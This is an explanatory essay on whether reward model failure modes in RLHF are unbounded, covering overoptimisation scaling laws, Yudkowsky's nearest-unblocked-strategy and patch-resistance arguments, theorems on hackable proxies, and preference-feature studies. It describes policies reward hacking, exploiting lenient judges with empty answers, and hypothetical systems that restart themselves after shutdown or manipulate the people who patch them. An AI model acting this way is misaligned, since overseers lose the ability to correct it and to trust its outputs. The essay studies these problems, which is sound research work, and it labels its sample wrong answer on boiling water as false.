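# Whether the Space of Reward Model Failure Modes Is Effectively Unbounded

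## What is a reward model, and what counts as one of its failure modes?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how highly a person would rate the answer. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a rule for what makes a good answer to an open-ended question, and people are too slow to grade every answer produced in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train a language model (the "policy") to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

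The score is only an approximation, so if a reward model overrates some sort of answer, training against it will push the policy towards that sort. People disagree about how far this can be repaired, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure mode. Some think open-ended text offers endless ways to earn an undeserved score, so no finite list of repairs will cover them. Others trace most undeserved scores to a few properties, such as length, confident tone and flattery, which they think training can remove.

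### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on choices between answers. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

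To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the probability that A is preferred to B is 0.73. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is −log P(winner over loser). If the contractor chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update raises r(B) relative to r(A).

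The loss does not account for why people chose an answer. If people pick longer answers because those answers tend to contain more information, a network that scores length will fit the data nearly as well as one that scores information. People's choices are also not very consistent. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of people whose choices were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

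### A wrong answer that wins

Suppose the prompt "Does boiling tap water remove lead?" receives three answers. Boiling does not remove lead, and it makes the lead slightly more concentrated because some of the water evaporates.

- Plain: "No. Boiling kills germs but leaves the lead in. Use a filter certified for lead."
- Hedged: "Probably not, though I'm not sure."
- Padded: "What a thoughtful question, and how good that you look after your family's health! Yes, absolutely. A rolling boil drives out heavy metals…", followed by four paragraphs on kettles.

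Suppose the reward model's score breaks down as follows. The figures are made up, and real networks don't contain an itemized breakdown like this, but researchers have documented all three biases in it. The last column shows the true reward, which is the real quality of the answer.

| Answer | Accuracy | Length | Confidence | Flattery | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
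| Hedged | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Padded | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

This reward model gives points for accuracy, but the padded answer still scores higher because three bonuses unrelated to lead add up to more than those points. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the padded answer to the plain one.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the policy writes the plain answer 40% of the time, the hedged one 59% and the padded one 1%. The averages for the selected answer are as follows.

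| N | Padded answer selected | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.92 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.92 | −0.85 |

At first, selection works as intended and removes the hedged answers. As the number of samples grows, the pool is more likely to contain the rare padded answer, which is selected whenever it appears. The score rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks early and then falls sharply.

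N is one measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the procedure pushes towards high scores. A more general measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, which is zero when the two are identical. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the starting one, averaged over the answers the optimised policy writes. For best-of-N, the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 5.9 units ("nats") for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

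Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity the policy maximises is

r(answer) − β × log(new probability / starting probability).

If the policy becomes 20 times as likely to write the padded answer as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so the answer's score falls from 3.0 to 2.7 with β = 0.1 and to 1.5 with β = 0.5. The policy that maximises the average penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. In the lead example, this policy writes the padded answer 4% of the time at β = 1, 57% at β = 0.25 and over 99% at β = 0.1.

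So the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's errors, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes of KL control in general. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger overestimates become rarer only slowly, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward even under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is the safer case. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026. It also slows training, and in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that recent recipes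 drop it where a fixed rule checks the answer. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model is risky.

### Overoptimisation

Practitioners had seen the rise and fall of true reward for years before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it requires a great many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

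The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

- d(α − β d) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α is roughly the initial rate of improvement and β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) governs the decline. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and by 25 nats the whole gain has gone. They had chosen the best-of-N formula on data up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so a gentler decline. More training data helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it bought no extra gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues cautioned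 that this might depend on their settings.

If a proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the true reward. A fall in the true reward must therefore come from a different kind of error. They suggest that the policy leaves the range of answers on which the proxy learned, and that patterns from inside that range, such as longer answers being better, stop holding. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people wanted short ones.

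The experiment had two limits. Its gold standard was itself a model, so it could not reveal cases where human labellers are fooled. The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

An imperfect proxy does not always make true reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks every output correctly, even though all its scores are wrong. Lambert's claim that overoptimisation is unavoidable in RLHF is therefore too strong if it means that every imperfect proxy must produce a fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-N and similar methods under standard assumptions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout,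 rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires squaring that number, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

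The change that matters most in practice concerns testing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that write a verdict on two stories, some of them after reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories (an audit distribution). Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the judge without reasoning reached the higher peak rating from a gold model. One policy trained against a reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is uncertain because the gold model was itself a judge without reasoning and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. The firmer lesson is that a reward model can do well on the audit distribution and badly on the answers a policy writes during training (the policy-induced distribution),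 which differ from those in the test set.

### What there might be endlessly many of

An exploit is a single answer that the reward model scores higher than its real quality deserves, such as the padded answer about lead. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that is easier to run. Under this test, an attack succeeds if it produces two answers that the reward model and the gold standard rank in opposite orders. The padded and plain answers also pass this test.

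A failure mode is a describable kind of exploit, such as "padded answers score too high", and it covers many individual answers. One exploit can belong to several failure modes, as a padded answer can. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) groups wordiness, flattery and formatting tricks into a broader category called "feature-level exploitation", where a feature is any measurable property of an answer. Developers respond to a failure mode with a patch, which may be new training data, a penalty or an edit to the network's internals.

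"Unbounded" can then mean three things.

It is close to trivially true that endlessly many answers can exploit a reward model. If a padded answer has 20 places where either of two words would do, it has more than a million variants, and most of them will score about the same. But a single patch for padding might fix all of them, so the number of exploits is a poor guide to how hard the reward model is to repair.

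Whether there are endlessly many distinct kinds of exploit is a real question, but the answer depends on how finely one describes them. Flattery could be one failure mode or several, such as praise for the question, praise for the person, and agreement with a mistaken belief. A count of kinds is meaningful only if the kinds match what patches actually fix. If a patch against overrating praise for the question also stops the reward model from overrating agreement with mistaken beliefs, the two are the same kind of failure.

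**"Unbounded" can mean that endlessly many patches are needed before a policy trained at a given pressure behaves acceptably.** Whether this is true depends on the pressure and on the standard of acceptable behaviour. In the lead example at N = 4, the selected answers are better on average than unselected ones, and a developer might reasonably patch nothing. At N = 64 they are no longer better. Removing only the length bonus lowers the padded answer's score to 1.8, below the plain answer's 2.0, so selection returns the plain answer practically every time. The reward model still overrates confidence and flattery, and the exploit still exists, but it does no harm at this pressure.

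The number of patches can also exceed the number of known kinds of failure if patches fail to generalise or open new holes. It also depends on how the policy searches. An exploit that the starting policy writes once in a million tries will almost never appear in 64 samples, but reinforcement learning can still reach it because each update builds on the last.

The third reading is the one that matters in practice, since a developer needs a policy that behaves well after training and can tolerate exploits that training never reaches. It is also closest to how researchers already judge reward models. Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable measure of robustness is how long RLHF can run before the policy starts to exploit the score. An argument can establish the first reading without settling the third, so the following sections treat the three separately.

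## Why might no finite set of patches be enough?

The case that patching never ends rests on four claims:

1. There are far more possible answers than anyone could check.
2. A patch that blocks one exploit leaves similar ones open.
3. Training finds the ones left open.
4. However many patches a reward model has had, some exploits remain.

If all four hold, a developer could keep patching forever and the reward model would still have exploits. Whether the trained policy keeps behaving badly also depends on how much damage the remaining exploits do, though people usually conclude that it will.

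### There are too many answers to check

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens (a short paragraph). Almost all are gibberish, but even if only three tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 5 × 10^47 readable paragraphs, while Gao and colleagues had only 100,000 comparisons for training their proxies.

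Strictly, the number of failure modes is finite for any maximum text length. The reward model's size also limits them, since a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits and can't hold infinitely many unrelated mistakes. "Unbounded" therefore has to mean "more than any developer could patch".

The count is right, but it is a poor guide to the number of patches needed, as with the million variants of one padded answer. A reward model whose only faults are the three bonuses from the lead example gives the wrong score to nearly all of the 10^500 strings, and three patches would fix every one. A second model whose error on each string is a separate random number makes about as many mistakes, but correcting one does nothing to correct any other. The models differ in how well an error on one answer predicts errors on others, and learning theory can bound the number of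 corrections only under assumptions about how errors are related.

### A patch leaves a neighbour open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave this claim its best-known form on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it can consider giving people heroin, that becomes its best plan, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any plan that involves it. The best plan is now cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and the system looks for an unlisted one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin willingly. After a penalty for that, the system goes back to helping with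 the garbage. Later it gains the ability to alter brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then nobody can edit its goal.

Suppose a system has goal U₁, and the programmers dislike its best available plan, X₁. They add a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, and the system settles on an acceptable plan. When its abilities grow and more plans become available, its new best plan, X₂, closely resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape P₁. This happens because the penalty ruled out X₁ without changing whatever had made it score well.

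Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three preconditions:

- The system is searching, so that whatever favoured X₁ will also favour a similar plan.
- The domain is rich, meaning too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of X₁.
- The system has no exact specification of what is valuable in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. If a program must not play in the centre, its programmer can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre while falling outside the definition of "centre". Size alone doesn't make patching endless. Chess is far too big to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for good play. Yudkowsky adds the case of a crude early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason.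 If the programmer forbids that, the program may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. Similarly, banning one kind of padding doesn't remove a reward model's general tendency to reward padding.

He uses the broader term "patch-resistant" for a difficulty that most simple fixes would only recreate somewhere else. Arbital's *Patch resistance* traces such difficulties to two main sources. One is a strategy that helps with almost any goal, such as staying switched on. If the programmers penalise deleting the shutdown code, the system restarts itself after each shutdown. If they penalise that, it builds a second program to continue its work. The other source is the complexity of what people want. A system told to produce smiles proposes to pin people's lips into place. If told instead to produce the brain states behind smiles, it proposes heroin. Each corrected description is still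 much simpler than the real aim, so the outcome that scores highest is still not what people want. Padding and flattery fit the second source, since a policy can write padded answers without resisting anything.

None of this is a claim that patching is impossible. Yudkowsky states that "patch-resistant" does not mean unsolvable. In the page's revision history on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, an earlier wording makes the term relative to the current state of the art. Under that wording, someone can call the problem patch-resistant even if they believe that a goal covering everything people value would mostly remove it, as long as nobody yet knows how to build such a goal.

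Developers seldom patch a reward model by writing a penalty for one specific act. They add labelled comparisons and hope that the network generalises. The claim that matters most for reward models is therefore Yudkowsky's, who thought that a set of human-labelled examples would be unlikely to cover all the dimensions of a complicated concept. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, asks whether a system could learn from enough patches to infer the rest. The heroin story can't settle this empirical question because all its patches are hand-written rules.

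Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, objected in a comment on the Arbital page that the design was a straw man. He thought nobody reasonable would build a system that maximises X minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because it looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich space whatever their designers intended. RLHF partly supports both views. Its target is learned from human choices rather than written as a rule, but the policy maximises a score over a rich space, and developers add penalties for length.

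Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested something close to Yudkowsky's sequence. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to score well under simulated regulations, with a second language model working out the consequences of each plan. After every round, they turned each successful exploit into a plain-language patch and added it to the rules. In five of the simulations they extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many of the patches banned particular wording without blocking the underlying mechanism, so later plans adapted to the wording and kept the same trick. But most of the simulations produced their highest scores early, and later exploits often scored low.

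This supports the claim that narrow patches leave similar failures possible. It is weaker evidence about learned reward models, since the patches here were sentences in a rulebook. Retraining a network on new comparisons might generalise further than adding a sentence does, or it might make some correct scores wrong.

### Training finds what is left open

A language model in RLHF clearly meets two of Yudkowsky's preconditions. Open-ended text is a rich domain, and no developer has an exact specification of a good answer to "How should I tell my brother I'm moving abroad?" Math problems with known numerical answers are closer to chess if a fixed rule checks the answers.

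The search precondition holds only in part. The system in the heroin story can consider any plan it can conceive, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the policy writes. An exploit therefore has to appear in the samples before training can favour it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much this matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used other language models to judge whether its answers matched the reference. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated an "exposure" before training:

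exposure = answers per training step × share of answers showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of its 256 answers per step and the judge accepts half of those, the pattern has an exposure of about 5, meaning that the judge accepts about five such answers per step. The patterns were so rare in the original policy (19 in 174,760 answers) that it never learned to exploit them in three control runs of 300 steps, although the judge readily accepted several of them. The researchers then planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on them, and the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six.

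A flaw in a judge can go unused for an entire training run, and a developer who patches flaws in order of how badly they fool the judge may be patching the wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the pattern that had taken over in the original run took over again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally taken over, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern took over.

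Those last two runs look like small examples of the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the replacement needn't resemble the blocked pattern. It has to be something that the policy already writes often enough and the judge often accepts. The replacements also took over quickly in large part because planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In ordinary training the next exploit may be far rarer, and the run may end before the policy finds it. Larger models may also find patterns outside the 14.

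### Some exploit always remains

Several theorems bear on whether patching could ever produce a reward model with no exploits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of the route that the optimisation takes. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, with

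J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is in fact a loss.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless, at least for a robot that follows a fixed plan.

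The harmless cases disappear once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies has volume, meaning it contains some policy and every slight variation in that policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The only exception is when the true reward itself gives every policy the same score. The result also holds for just the policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because that set has volume too. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, which text with a maximum length satisfies.

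The answers about lead in tap water show how strict this is. Suppose that after much patching the reward model scores the plain, hedged and padded answers 2.0, 1.9 and 0, which matches the order of their true rewards (1.0, 0.5 and −1.0). It would still score a policy that always hedges above one that writes the plain answer 80% of the time and the padded one 20% of the time (1.9 against 1.6 on average), even though the second policy has the higher average true reward (0.6 against 0.5).

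| Policy | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always hedged | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 80% plain, 20% padded | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Always plain | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The reward model scores the hedging policy above the mixture, but the mixture has the higher true reward. The pair is therefore hackable, even though the reward model ranks all the individual answers correctly. Yet the policy that maximises the reward model's score always writes the plain answer, which is also the best one. To be unhackable under this definition, the reward model would have to rank the answers correctly and also make the gaps between their scores exactly proportional to the gaps in true reward.

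By contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, to exclude a degenerate case in which the policies differ only along a single line. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists but does not provide a way to learn it from human choices.

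Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The theorem gives good grounds for the first claim but isn't enough to establish the second. They largely concede this when discussing its limits, where they call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A developer can reasonably ask for a much weaker property. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This rules out the case where the first policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy but is worse under the true reward.

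Good test results can't show that a reward model has reached even the weaker standard, because optimisation changes which answers the policy writes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes. Suppose the reward model scores the plain and hedged answers perfectly and overrates the padded one by 4 points. The starting policy writes the padded answer 1% of the time, so the average error on its answers is 0.04. If training raises that 1% to 99%, the average error becomes 3.96, with no change to the reward model. In general, an answer that appears with probability p can have an error as large as ε/p while adding only ε to the average. If an answer appears once in a million times, an average error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10,000 points on that answer, though a real network may make no such error.

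### From one exploit to endless patches

Other theorems are meant to show that the remaining errors do serious harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that leaves out some of the things people care about. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and limited attention means that the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best allocation gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6.4, the total is 18.8, so optimising the proxy can raise the total for a while but eventually leaves it lower than it started.

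Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy of this sort eventually drives people's total utility below any given level. Improving one attribute must come at the expense of others, and the trade must eventually stop being worthwhile. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and the optimiser must push the proxy as high as it will go. Single chatbot answers fit these conditions imperfectly, since one answer can only be so bad and developers stop training early. A reward model also takes the whole answer as input, so it may respond to every attribute but weight some of them wrongly.

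*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a related argument explicitly about AI training and compares the cycle of patching to whack-a-mole. In its model, an AI system divides limited effort among N qualities, but the evaluation measures only K of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. If two qualities matter equally but only one is measured, λ is 0.8, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 96% of its effort into the measured quality and 4% into the other. An even split would be best.

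Wang and Huang call this a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but N is finite in their model, so a designer who added the N − K missing qualities with the right weights would remove the distortion. Their claim of endless growth depends on the further assumption that every pair of tools a system uses creates a new quality to check. Under that assumption, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050, so evaluation falls behind unless its budget grows just as fast. This argument applies to systems that keep gaining abilities, and doesn't show that one reward model for one fixed task needs endless patches. Wang and Huang also accept that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, which is a problem for any count of failure modes.

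Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper also contains a result that favours patching, in which the human replaces the proxy at regular intervals. If the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates, and the human always picks the attributes that matter most at that moment, utility is guaranteed to rise until those attributes no longer matter more than the rest. If the optimiser also leaves attributes outside the proxy unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state, so a finite number of updates gets within any chosen distance of it. This works even though each proxy includes only two attributes and would do harm if optimised indefinitely. However, the human must know how much each attribute matters in the current state, which developers of reward models mostly don't know.

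An imperfect reward model can also be good enough without repair. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N selection can do as well as any method using the same imperfect reward model, if the starting policy covers good answers well enough and the developer tunes N.

The most direct attempt to prove that patching can't keep up comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, and argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their theorem puts a lower limit on the information about human preferences, in bits, that a proxy must contain if a highly capable system is to optimise it safely:

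bits ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger the further the required value is above what the system would achieve by optimising an unrelated goal. If the required value is 0.5 and the unrelated goal gives 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is at most one in a million, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits. One human choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, or 2.3 billion if a were one in a billion.

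The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, as with the reward model whose error on each string was a separate random number. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value into cells and using *a* for the chance of reaching a cell rather than a single outcome. If the system could reach some cell half the time, the requirement would drop from 2.3 million bits to about 5. They doubt that grouping helps this much in practice, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or unattainable together, and then *a* hardly changes.

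That doubt is more persuasive for an agent running a power grid than for a chatbot. A chatbot's policy can write any answer to a given prompt, so a equals 1 and the limit is only 2.3 bits. The limit becomes large again over many different prompts, but only if learning what makes a good answer to one prompt reveals nothing about the others. The size of the patching problem therefore depends on how far a correction carries over from one answer to the next, which the theorem takes as an assumption. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition and for any amount of information above zero, some proxy within that amount beats having no information if the optimisation pressure is low enough.

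## Do exploits share a few underlying features?

People who think patching can work believe that most exploits rely on the same few features, like the three bonuses in the lead example, so they expect a correction to one answer to carry over to many others.

### From white vases to all vases

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then add rules for red vases and for black ones with enamel. Armstrong proposes using these rules, which he calls patches, as training examples instead, so that the robot learns what they have in common and stops breaking vases of any kind. He notes that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place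 and any light.

He also hoped that systems could generalize much further. He asked whether a system given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people's orders could work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left the question open, and worried that the system might learn to manipulate the people giving it patches.

A commenter saw reason for optimism because neural networks tend to fit simple, smooth functions before complicated ones. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. "Don't break white vases" is more complicated than "don't break vases", so the network should learn the right rule in that case. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any account of why they press it, and it fits every example. Armstrong agreed and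 added that he no longer really agreed with his own post.

Reward models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer patches the reward model from the lead example with new comparisons in which a plain answer beats a padded one, to teach it that padding is worthless. The shorter answer wins every comparison, so the model could instead learn the simpler rule that shorter is better. It would then score a bare "No." above the plain answer, even though the plain answer also tells the reader to buy a filter. The developer can rule this out by adding pairs in which a long, informative answer beats a short, empty one, but only if they think to do so.

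### How few features predict people's choices

Armstrong's argument needs the patches to have something simple in common. The best evidence that they might comes from studies of preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features behind the choices in seven widely used datasets, without deciding in advance what to look for. They did it in three steps:

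1. An off-the-shelf model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's leaves a list that represents how the two differ. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components, using only about four for any one pair. That restriction pushes each component towards a single recognisable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.
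2. A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strongly active and writes a short description of it. Another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the component only if those judgements track its activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each surviving feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

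Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate there by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31.

On five of the datasets, Movva and colleagues tested how much the features captured by predicting people's choices from the 32 components alone and comparing the result with a reward model they trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen win higher than a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

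| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

About two-thirds of what a reward model with 3 billion parameters learns about people's choices can be captured by 32 features, of which only about four matter for a given pair of responses. Allowing more features mostly produced repeats and barely improved the predictions. The features also correspond somewhat to the reasons people give. In 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, where annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, against 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

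Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, got an even smaller number with a different method. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena, then merged the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. Only 21 of these were each present in at least 1% of the data, and together they covered more than 89% of the reasons. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). When 50 people judged why others had preferred an answer, they picked "other" only about 8% of the time.

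But categories this broad aren't much help to someone writing a patch. "Accuracy" covers every false statement a policy could make, and the researchers found that even "concise" means something different in programming than in the arts. They also discarded 209 rarer categories, and an exploit that seldom appears in ordinary answers could easily belong to one of those.

Movva and colleagues' features are narrower, and one of them led to a patch. Chatbot Arena's voters often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was most active and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. The patched model still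 got more than half the safety questions wrong, but the fix spread beyond the relabeled pairs to the test questions, as Armstrong had hoped.

### What the comparisons leave open

A third of the reward model's gain is still unexplained, and the share is more than two-thirds on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Much of this gain is lost before the autoencoder is applied, since a predictor that uses all 1,536 numbers in the embedding recovers only 77% of the gain on average. The unexplained share doesn't prove that people judge answers on hundreds of grounds, because they may be responding to a few more things that the embedding represents badly.

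Embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is true. An embedding can easily represent that an answer confidently recommends boiling water to remove lead, but whether the advice works depends on facts about lead. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before the analysis. Their 32 features therefore describe how people choose when there is no right answer to check, and a reward model's factual errors could be much more varied.

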